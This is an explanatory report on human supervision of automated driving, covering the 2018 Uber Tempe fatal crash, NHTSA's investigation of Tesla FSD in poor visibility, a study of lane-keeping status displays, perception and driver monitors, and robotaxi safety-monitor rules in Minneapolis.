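Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when nothing was there. This was a reasonable worry. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, although the NTSB does not attribute them to false alarms. Uber therefore set a high threshold for emergency braking and relied on the operator to deal with real hazards. It also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, which left them little time.

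Besides the lost second, the limit on how quickly braking could increase also mattered. The limit was 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking. A rough calculation suggests that the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39 even if it had started braking at once. Uber later raised the limit to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

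An unmodified Volvo XC90 might have avoided the pedestrian, because it came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. In the test car, both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Volvo's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its brakes would have engaged at 1.4 seconds. In 17 versions the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results come from the manufacturer and assume ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than the 43 mph limit of its pedestrian protection. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with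 a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### What an attentive operator could have done

Vasquez had an independent view through the windscreen. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked her line of sight from the moment the radar detected Herzberg. Four nights later, police drove the same car towards an officer who wore dark clothes and held a bicycle. The driver could see the officer when the car was 194 metres from the crash site, but was travelling at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian. An ordinary driver would probably have been closer before noticing her.

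In the dashboard camera's video, Herzberg emerges from the dark about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at night found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggests. Sheila Polk, a county attorney who reviewed the case, also thought the video was probably inaccurate. In a letter to another prosecutor, Polk (2019) recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Someone monitoring the car remotely through that camera would have had much less time to notice Herzberg than Vasquez had.

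The car's display gave the operator little help. A tablet showed the route and the car's movement and let her record unusual events for the engineers, but it displayed no alert about Herzberg. The warning sounded when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg, too late for anyone to respond.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car was leaving a bend when its radar detected Herzberg. Drivers in a bend do not usually look beyond their lane, so investigators did not assume that an attentive driver would have noticed her then. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the crash site, just after she had entered the left through lane. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding.

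This estimate may be stricter than necessary. The investigators assumed that the operator had to brake at least two seconds before impact because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. But a car that is braking also takes longer to reach the point of impact. With the braking force that police measured, the car could stop from 44 mph in about 21 metres, so the operator could have started braking as late as 1.2 seconds before the expected impact. If the brakes had taken full effect at once, an operator who braked 2.5 seconds after reaching the straight would have stopped about three metres short of Herzberg, and one who took three seconds would have hit her at about 24 mph.

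An attentive operator would probably have avoided hitting Herzberg, though not certainly. Some drivers in the Volvo test-track experiment had a similar amount of time to react and still crashed because they expected the car to act.

### Where Vasquez was looking

Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Police counted 204 downward looks in 11.8 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during her first loop of the route.

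In the last three minutes or so, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds. The final one began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. Police said she looked up even later, half a second before the crash, according to *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018). Either way, she looked up too late to stop.

The streaming company's records show that Vasquez's account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data show no interaction at that time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said instead that she had been looking at a messaging app on a work phone on her knee, while the programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. This might make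 her reason for looking down more sympathetic, but she would still not have been watching the road.

### Staffing and supervision

When Vasquez started her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet made recording simpler and the change allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez had started in the laptop role and began working alone on 25 October. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

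The NTSB criticised the change to a single operator because a second person could have spotted the hazard and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. A lone operator also had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Experiments have found automation bias in teams too, so a second operator might still have missed the hazard. But Vasquez would have found it much harder to stream a television programme unnoticed with a colleague beside her.

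Uber already had a camera pointing at the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Before the crash, between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Company policy called for dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured whether she watched the road.

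Operators could also drive for up to four and a half hours before a mandatory break, though Uber recommended one every two and a half hours. Both periods are much longer than the half hour after which detection fell in Mackworth's clock test. But the NTSB found no sign of fatigue in Vasquez, and she had been driving for less than an hour when the crash happened.

### The criminal case

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of protection against complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

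Tempe police considered the crash "entirely avoidable", according to CarAdvice's *Uber ‘safety driver’ was watching Hulu before fatal crash*. They calculated that Vasquez could have braked 43 metres before the crash site and stopped with more than 10 metres to spare. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Polk's office in another county. In March 2019 she found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and returned the case for a decision on other charges. Her letter gives no reasons for that finding. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

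Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that the prosecutor argued at the hearing that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

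### Was Vasquez a "moral crumple zone"?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

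Much of the Tempe case fits her description. Uber decided how the software tracked objects, when the car would brake, whether Volvo's safety system stayed on and how many people sat in the car. Vasquez controlled none of this, yet she was the only person to face criminal charges. Visual Expert, a website that analyses accidents, argues that police ignored how much worse people perform as supervisors of automation than as drivers. It also accuses the NTSB of contradicting itself by stressing in its analysis how poor people are at monitoring, then naming Vasquez's inattention as the cause.

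A strong reply is that Vasquez had real control over the car and chose to do something that made that control useless. She could see the road, and her brakes and steering worked. Uber had told her not to use a phone, and True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* describes a poster in the company's garage warning against it. Her case differs from that of a driver who watches carefully but misreads a confusing situation in the last second.

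The reply justifies holding Vasquez responsible, but it does not show that Uber had adequate oversight. She could have put her phone away, but only Uber could reduce the chance that any of its operators would look away at the wrong moment. Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones, so it should have expected another to do so.

The NTSB's conclusions are also less contradictory than Visual Expert suggests. An attentive person could probably have prevented the crash, and it was predictable that a person in Vasquez's position would not stay attentive. The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to Uber, regulators and an association of state officials, and none to individual operators. Elish's argument therefore fits the criminal outcome better than the accident investigation.

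### Did the rule make a flawed system acceptable?

Ben Green objects to the rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people often cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The policies can then legitimise flawed systems, because officials can point to the human overseer instead of dealing with the flaws. Green was writing about government decisions, such as those that use risk scores, so applying his argument to a test car extends it.

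Under an Arizona executive order of 1 March 2018, a company testing a car with nobody inside had to state in writing that the car met federal safety standards, or had an exemption, and could reach a reasonably safe state after a failure. A company with an operator inside did not have to submit anything, so Uber submitted nothing. Arizona accepted an operator's presence in place of even this modest check, without requiring companies to show that the operator could catch the car's mistakes.

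The operator's presence also affected the design of the car. Suppressing emergency braking would have been hard to defend in a car without an operator. Having one let Uber treat it as a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, without anyone having to establish how often operators would intervene in time.

But a developer has to test an unfinished system somewhere, and simulations and closed courses cannot reproduce everything that happens on public roads. Removing the operator would have made Uber's tests more dangerous. Green's own proposal avoids this problem, since he would require institutions to show that a system is appropriate and that human oversight of it works before relying on that oversight. Uber could have done some of this before anyone was hurt by using the recordings it already had to measure how often, and for how long, its operators looked away.

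### Safety operators after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it had changed the car and the operator's job. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of an impact, and left Volvo's safety system on. The earlier conflict was resolved by changing the radar frequency and agreeing which system's braking command took priority. Uber's own simulation suggested that the new software would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

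Uber again put two people in each car, after at least 30 hours of new instruction. A camera monitored the driver. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two.

Uber also confined testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The lower speed may have helped the operators more than the extra training did. At 44 mph, a driver who saw Herzberg on entering the straight had about 2.7 seconds before they needed to brake hard, but would have had about six seconds at 25 mph.

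Pennsylvania issued testing guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced it. Permit applicants had to explain how they would deal with inattentive operators. Tests above 25 mph required either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. The permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had obtained one by late 2019, and all used two operators. California made permits compulsory and required operator training, while Arizona had added no requirements for tests with an operator inside.

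SAE International had published guidelines on training and supervising test operators in March 2015, three years before the crash, but written guidance alone was not enough to prevent it. The federal road safety regulator asked developers only for voluntary safety reports. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test with an operator in California alone. The NTSB recommended that the regulator make the reports compulsory and assess them, including whether companies adequately monitored their operators' attention.

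Uber's new programme and Pennsylvania's guidance are good reasons to expect better monitoring, but the NTSB does not report how many failures the new two-person crews caught or missed. California requires companies to report how often their systems disengage, including when an operator takes over, but these reports do not provide a detection rate either, because an operator who fails to notice a mistake does not take over. Critics also warned that companies might make their systems disengage less readily to improve their figures. To measure how well its operators monitor, a company would have to search its recordings for the failures they missed as well as those they caught.

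## Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Uber paid Vasquez to watch the road and could check whether she did. Car owners who use driver assistance do much the same job without pay, training or a supervisor. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and motorways. It is a Level 2 system, so the owner remains the driver and has to catch its mistakes.

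Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) perceives the road only through cameras, which sun glare, fog and dust can blind. On 17 October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating four crashes in such conditions. One involved a Model Y and the others Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation to its second stage, an engineering analysis (EA26002). The document that opened the analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but NHTSA has not found that FSD has a safety defect.

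### The fatal crash in Arizona

A Tesla Model Y running FSD hit and killed Johna Story, 71, on Interstate 17 in Arizona in November 2023. She had stopped to help after two other vehicles collided. According to a state police statement reported by KQED, that collision happened just after 5 p.m. on 27 November and blocked the left lane. (NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November.) Carscoops describes video from the Tesla in which direct sunlight obscures the road ahead. Axios (2025) said the footage illustrates the risk of sun or dust blinding the system.

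The driver may have seen more or less than the video shows. In the Uber case, the dashboard video made the road look much darker than investigators found it. Tesla has since settled a lawsuit over the Arizona crash, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, so that lawsuit will not produce a court ruling on what an attentive driver could have seen.

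Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The next day it began developing an update to the software meant to warn drivers when visibility is too poor for the cameras.

### What the warning software should do

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. It developed a *degradation detection system* for its camera-only approach, which is meant to recognise when poor visibility has impaired the cameras and warn the driver early enough to respond.

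Detecting poor visibility is harder than detecting a broken camera because an image with no car in it may show an empty road or a road where glare hides a car. The software has to tell these apart using other signs, such as washed-out contrast, and Tesla has to choose how strong those signs must be before the software raises an alert. As with a human watcher, a lower threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms.

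NHTSA is investigating how Tesla made that choice. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, tells Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless slowing in poor visibility. For each change, NHTSA wants the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections, and any trade-offs Tesla observed. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking away can hear a chime but is unlikely to notice a yellow message, although Tesla may have had a good reason for the update, since drivers learn to ignore a warning that sounds too often.

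The warning also has to arrive in time. NHTSA divides the sequence into intervals and asks for the length of each:

- from the moment the fog or glare comes into view until the software recognises it
- from recognition until the software decides whether to stay engaged
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

All of these use up the time the driver has to avoid a crash. At 70 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 148 metres to stop. If a stationary car is blocking the lane, the alert has to come about 4.7 seconds before the Tesla would reach it. With two seconds' warning, this driver would hit the car at 70 mph, before starting to brake.

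### Findings and allegations

It is easy to read more into an open investigation than the regulator has concluded. The main claims have quite different standing.

| Claim | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| In the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash | NHTSA | Finding from the incident data so far |
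| In additional crashes found in Tesla's replies, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it | NHTSA | Finding from Tesla's replies |
| Both the original and the updated warning system fail to warn drivers appropriately | NHTSA | Concern, and the alleged defect under investigation |
| Drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene | NHTSA | Possibility suggested by the circumstances of the nine crashes |
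| The update may have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla | The company's own analysis, which NHTSA reports |
| A new way of reading the cameras eliminates the effect of glare | Tesla | Public claim, for which NHTSA has requested evidence |

The public documents describe the timing of the alerts no more precisely than "immediately before" the crashes. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for the time between the last visibility alert and each crash. It also asked Tesla to sort the alerts into visual ones, visual ones with sound, and ones that are "non-driver facing". The third category suggests that the software can register a problem without showing it to the driver. An engineer could find such an alert in the log afterwards, but it would not have warned the driver.

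NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it, so a crash still counts if the system hands over control a second before impact. NHTSA excludes conditions that the car can compensate for, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on or darkness with the headlights on.

The number of crashes is probably higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

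The number also doesn't measure how dangerous FSD is in glare. That would require knowing how far people drove with it in those conditions, and comparing their crash rate with that of manual drivers, who crash in glare too. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in poor visibility alone. FSD might still prevent more crashes than it causes, but NHTSA's question is narrower. Tesla relies on the driver to cover for FSD's failures, and a system with a good overall record could still give the driver no usable warning.

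### Why only three of the nine?

Tesla's analysis found that the updated software "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. As far as Tesla could tell, the update would not have changed the other six.

NHTSA's published documents do not explain the figure. The new software might still have failed to recognise the conditions in the other six, or it might have recognised them too late for a warning to help. These two problems would need different remedies. Better training data might help the software recognise dust, but if dust blows across a motorway three seconds ahead of the car, even perfect recognition leaves the driver very little time. In that case the car would have to slow down by itself.

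*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), with which NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation, also discusses Tesla's claim from an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described this as using the camera sensor's light measurements before the usual processing turns them into a picture. That could recover detail that the processing discards, but not light that dust blocked from reaching the sensor. It also cannot recover detail where part of the sensor has reached its maximum reading, because additional light no longer changes that reading. NHTSA now wants Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether the method would have improved detection.

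Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA says it appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public and NHTSA does not describe its argument, so the title alone does not show that Tesla's engineers thought removing radar was a mistake.

Much of Tesla's account is missing for the same reason. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire reply, so no public version exists. Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on crash data, driver alerts and "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA has announced no recall and has not closed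 the case. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths in crashes where FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot system was reportedly on. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about these crashes, and nothing so far connects them to EA26002.

### What the driver could detect

Drivers can't safely judge what the car's cameras can detect from what they can see themselves. A driver can see fog through the windscreen but not how it affects the cameras. Eyes and cameras also have different weaknesses. A driver facing a low sun can pull down the visor, put on sunglasses or move their head, while the car's cameras are fixed in place. A smear on the glass in front of a camera may be invisible from the driver's seat. In other conditions, the camera may do better than the eye.

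If the driver can see the road well but the cameras cannot, the driver could prevent a crash but has little reason to expect one. If neither can see the road, the driver at least knows that visibility is poor. If the cameras work but the driver is dazzled, FSD may drive well, but the driver cannot usefully supervise it.

The car's screen shows the vehicles that FSD has detected, so a driver could notice one the system has missed by comparing the screen with the road. But checking the screen means looking away from the road in poor visibility, when watching it matters most. NHTSA has asked for reconstructions of what the screen would have shown before each crash.

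The simplest defence is for drivers to take over whenever fog, dust or glare appears, which requires no information from the car. This would work quite well if drivers believed it was necessary. NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a complaint about fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision. An owner who has read all of this could sensibly conclude that they should keep watching in fog, but not that they should switch FSD off.

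Having a warning can add to the problem, because a driver who knows that the car has an alert for poor visibility may take the lack of one as evidence that the cameras are working well enough. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the alert fails to appear when it should. Nobody has published that rate for FSD, though there is now an estimate for a simpler kind of display.

### How much does a reassuring display tell the driver?

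Many cars with lane-keeping assistance show on the dashboard whether they have detected the lane markings. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this display reports bad conditions, using 39,800 seconds of real driving in 13 models from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda.

Nobody can look up the right answer for each second, since no agreed standard exists for when markings are too hard to perceive. The researchers therefore compared three imperfect signals:

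- the status on the car's own display, "detected" or "not detected"
- the confidence of openpilot, a separate lane-detection system running on a device fixed to the windscreen
- whether the driver made an unusually strong steering input in the next three seconds

They combined these signals in a *latent-class model*, a method from medicine for judging diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. The model assumes that the markings are either adequately visible or degraded in each second, and that each signal indicates which with some error. A signal's *sensitivity* is the share of degraded seconds that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of seconds with adequately visible markings that it leaves unflagged. *Prevalence* is the share of all seconds that are degraded.

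Suppose the display shows "not detected", openpilot has low confidence and the driver does not steer hard. With the estimated values, the model expects this combination in the following share of seconds:

0.13 × 0.47 × 0.80 × 0.71 + 0.87 × 0.16 × 0.01 × 0.94 = 0.036

The first product is the contribution from degraded seconds, and the second is the contribution from good seconds. Three yes-or-no signals can combine in eight ways, and the computer searches for the sensitivities, specificities and prevalence that best reproduce how often each combination occurred.

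The display's estimated sensitivity was 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.62. In other words, it reported fewer than half of the degraded seconds. Its specificity was 0.84, and the prevalence was 0.13. From these three numbers we can calculate how likely the markings are to be degraded when the display shows "detected":

P(degraded, given "detected") = (0.13 × 0.53) / (0.13 × 0.53 + 0.87 × 0.84) = 0.069 / 0.800 = 8.6%

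Yang and colleagues' own predictive value of 0.92 gives 8%, and the difference is due to rounding. A driver who ignored the display would put the chance at 13%, so "detected" reduces the risk by only about a third. "Not detected" raises the chance to about 30%, so most of those reports occur when the markings are fine.

The sample consists of difficult driving, so these chances are too high for an ordinary journey. If only 2% of seconds were degraded and the display performed the same way, the chance that a second was degraded when the display read "detected" would be about 1.3%. Almost all of the drop from the sample's figure would come from the easier road.

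The manufacturers differed a good deal:

| | Toyota | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds that the display reported | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| Good seconds that it left unflagged | 75% | 89% | 98% |
| Chance of degradation when it showed "detected" | 11% | 9% | 1% |
| Seconds per hour showing "detected" while openpilot had low confidence | 271 | 209 | 37 |

The Honda figures suggest that a more complete display is possible, but they don't prove that Honda builds better displays, because they come from one model and include much less degraded driving. The vehicle model alone predicted the display's status almost as well as the model combined with the light, the road surface and the state of the markings. Toyota's display showed "not detected" less often on faded markings (21% of the time) than on clear ones (31%).

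In half of the periods when openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the display never showed "not detected". In the other half, the message usually appeared at once, so waiting a moment longer for the display to change would not help the driver. This failure to show the message differs from the late alerts that NHTSA describes in some of the Tesla crashes.

### What happened in the silent seconds

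The driver was steering, usually through a sharp turn, in 78% of the seconds when the display showed "detected" but openpilot had low confidence. The other 22%, about 48 seconds an hour, are more worrying because the system was steering and gave no sign of trouble. After adjusting for speed, road curvature and vehicle model, Yang and colleagues found that the car moved around in its lane about 60% more over the next three seconds than it did when both signals were good. On straight roads, it moved sideways by more than half a metre in 36% of these cases, compared with 3% when both signals were good.

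Drivers steered hard more often after silent seconds, but the difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for the steering that the road required. The drivers were following the bend, and there is no sign that they noticed the problem themselves and corrected the system.

The most important assumption behind these results is that the three signals make their errors independently. If rain on the windscreen causes the car's camera and openpilot's to make the same mistake, the model will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. When the researchers repeated the analysis with different amounts of shared error, the display's overall sensitivity fell to between 0.39 and 0.45, so the original estimate was, if anything, too high. The data cannot show how much error the signals share. The eight combinations of signals supply seven independent frequencies, and the model needs all seven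 to estimate its seven unknowns, which leaves none to test the assumption.

A second limit is that the "degraded" state inferred by the model follows openpilot's confidence very closely, and nobody outside the manufacturers can observe what the factory systems perceived. In some silent seconds, openpilot may have perceived the road poorly while the car's own camera did not, in which case the display was right. The extra movement in the lane suggests that this does not explain all of them, but openpilot also supplied the measurements of lane position, which are noisier when its confidence is low. Noise is a less likely explanation, though, because the extra movement was about as large on clear markings and in daylight, where those measurements are most reliable.

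### Software that monitors perception

Tesla's degradation detector is a *perception monitor*, software that runs alongside the perception system and estimates when that system has become unreliable. Some monitors use the perception network's uncertainty. Others check whether the current image resembles the network's training images, or compare one sensor with another.

Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the second kind in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020). They trained a network to compress and rebuild images of the road. Such a network rebuilds unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error can trigger an alarm. In a driving simulator with unfamiliar conditions added, the monitor predicted 77% of the car's failures up to six seconds ahead. Six seconds would be enough for the 70 mph driver described above. But real roads vary much more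 than simulated ones, and every harmless novelty could set off a false alarm.

False alarms are a serious obstacle because the monitor checks so often. Suppose it checks once a second, catches 77% of degraded seconds and raises a false alarm in only 1% of good ones. If one second in 1,000 is degraded, it will produce about 39 alarms an hour, fewer than three of them real, and drivers would soon ignore them. A designer can require several alarms in a row before the car alerts the driver, but that delays the alert.

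A monitor that raises the alarm when a model rates an image as improbable can do worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar images. Researchers score a monitor by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) tested several kinds of model that estimate how probable an image is. The models were trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, then given photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data. They rated the house numbers as more probable than the kind of picture they had trained on, so a monitor built on those ratings would have scored below 0.5.

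That experiment shows that a monitor needs testing on the failures it is meant to catch. It used small photographs of single objects rather than driving scenes, so it doesn't show that road monitors in general are useless. An unfamiliar scene is also different from a perception failure, since a car can handle a strange scene correctly and can miss a pedestrian on a street like thousands in its training data.

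Comparing different sensors avoids some of these problems. Radar works through fog and glare that blind a camera, so if the radar detects something solid where the camera detects open road, the car has reason to warn the driver. The designer still has to decide which sensor the car should rely on when they disagree. Radar also detects bridges and roadside signs, and a car that braked for all of them would risk being hit from behind.

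### Sensors that watch the driver

Carmakers also try to make sure that someone is paying attention when perception fails. The older method measures the small twisting force, or torque, that a hand puts on the steering wheel, which shows only roughly whether someone is holding or turning it. In the Toyota data from the lane-keeping study, the middle half of readings ran from 17 to 79 units while the system was steering and from 85 to 189 while the driver was. This method can fail to detect a relaxed hand, and it can register a weight hung on the wheel as a driver.

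A torque sensor also can't detect where the driver is looking. The NTSB criticized this in its 2017 report on the Florida crash in which a Tesla failed to respond to a white truck. Tesla's older Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the journey, but the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB concluded that steering torque is a poor measure of a driver's engagement, because driving is mainly a visual task and a person can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

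Driver-facing cameras come closer to measuring attention. They usually track the driver's head, eyes and eyelids with infrared light, and software uses this data to estimate whether the driver is looking ahead or falling asleep. Sunglasses or a hand in front of the face can interfere with the tracking. Even a perfect camera would not measure whether the driver has understood what is on the road, so it would have classed as attentive many of the Volvo drivers who watched the road and still hit the obstacle.

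Carmakers also choose how strictly to enforce attention, and neither a torque sensor nor a camera can compensate for a permissive rule. When someone asked Musk whether they could text while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." NHTSA has asked Tesla to list every activity it considers acceptable while FSD is driving, and to supply its evidence on how those activities affect a driver's ability to take over in poor visibility. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards on 14 driver assistance systems, including how they monitor drivers and respond to inattention. It gave 11 of them its lowest rating, "poor".

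### UN Regulation 171

The most detailed international rules on driver monitoring are in UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024 for what it calls driver control assistance systems. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and the direction of the driver's gaze or head. If the driver looks away for five seconds while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h, the car must warn them to return their eyes to the road. If they don't respond, the warnings must become more insistent, and eventually the car must stop itself.

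Five seconds is a long limit when a failure is silent. A car at 70 mph covers 156 metres in that time, more than the stopping distance in the earlier example. The rule is better suited to detecting a driver who has fallen asleep or become absorbed in a phone than one who glances down at the wrong moment. A much shorter limit would detect more of those glances but would also flag ordinary ones, such as a check of the mirrors followed by the speedometer.

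Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to set out the conditions in which the system works, and forbids them from misleading customers about what it can do. The car must inform the driver when it detects that it has reached the limits of those conditions. This requirement has the same gap as Tesla's degradation detector, since a car can't warn the driver about a limit it has failed to detect. The regulation sets no minimum share of perception failures that the car must report or that the driver must catch.

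The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, so none of this governed the cars in NHTSA's investigation.

### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise has radar as well as the better kind of driver monitoring. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways as long as a camera detects that they are watching the road. Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise still hit stationary cars in a traffic lane at night in two crashes in early 2024, both investigated by the NTSB. The first, in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, killed one person. The second, in Philadelphia on 3 March, killed two.

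A design choice partly explains the crashes, which look like perception failures. When NHTSA upgraded its BlueCruise investigation in January 2025, it reported that Ford's cruise control does not respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or more. Ford designed it this way to prevent false braking for objects detected at long range. Uber suppressed emergency braking because of the same trade-off, and Ford, like Uber, left the driver to handle the cases the system ignored.

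A BlueCruise driver therefore has to know beforehand that the car may not brake for a stopped vehicle, because they cannot learn this from the road or the camera. A driver who doesn't know may see the stopped car in good time but, like some of the Volvo drivers, wait for their own car to act, because it has been slowing smoothly behind moving traffic for an hour.

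## Robotaxis with monitors in the car or at a distance

A robotaxi has no owner behind the wheel, so a company that wants someone to watch the road has to pay a person to do it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers in several US cities with nobody in the driver's seat. On 1 October 2026, the city council of Minneapolis, where Waymo was still testing, voted 7–6 to forbid this.

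The "Workers Drive Minneapolis" ordinance would have required robotaxi companies, from October 2027, to get a city licence and put a human safety monitor in every car. The monitor would have had to hold a driving licence, earn at least the minimum wage and have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. It would have been the first rule of its kind in a US city, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day. On 15 October seven council members voted to override him, two short of the nine needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

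### Access to the controls

The ordinance required someone with a driving licence to sit in the driver's seat and monitor the car rather than control it directly. The software drove, and the ordinance guaranteed only that someone could reach the controls.

Bills in the Minnesota legislature took the same approach. *H. F. No. 4216* (Sencer-Mura, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defined a "human safety operator" as a properly licensed person in the driver's seat. The Minnesota Senate's *SF 4381 Summary* describes an operator who must be able to monitor the vehicle and intervene if necessary. The legislature passed no rules on driverless cars, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Existing traffic law generally assumes that a driver is present to take responsibility after a crash. A monitor in the driver's seat would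 have been an obvious person to blame, whether or not they could have prevented the crash.

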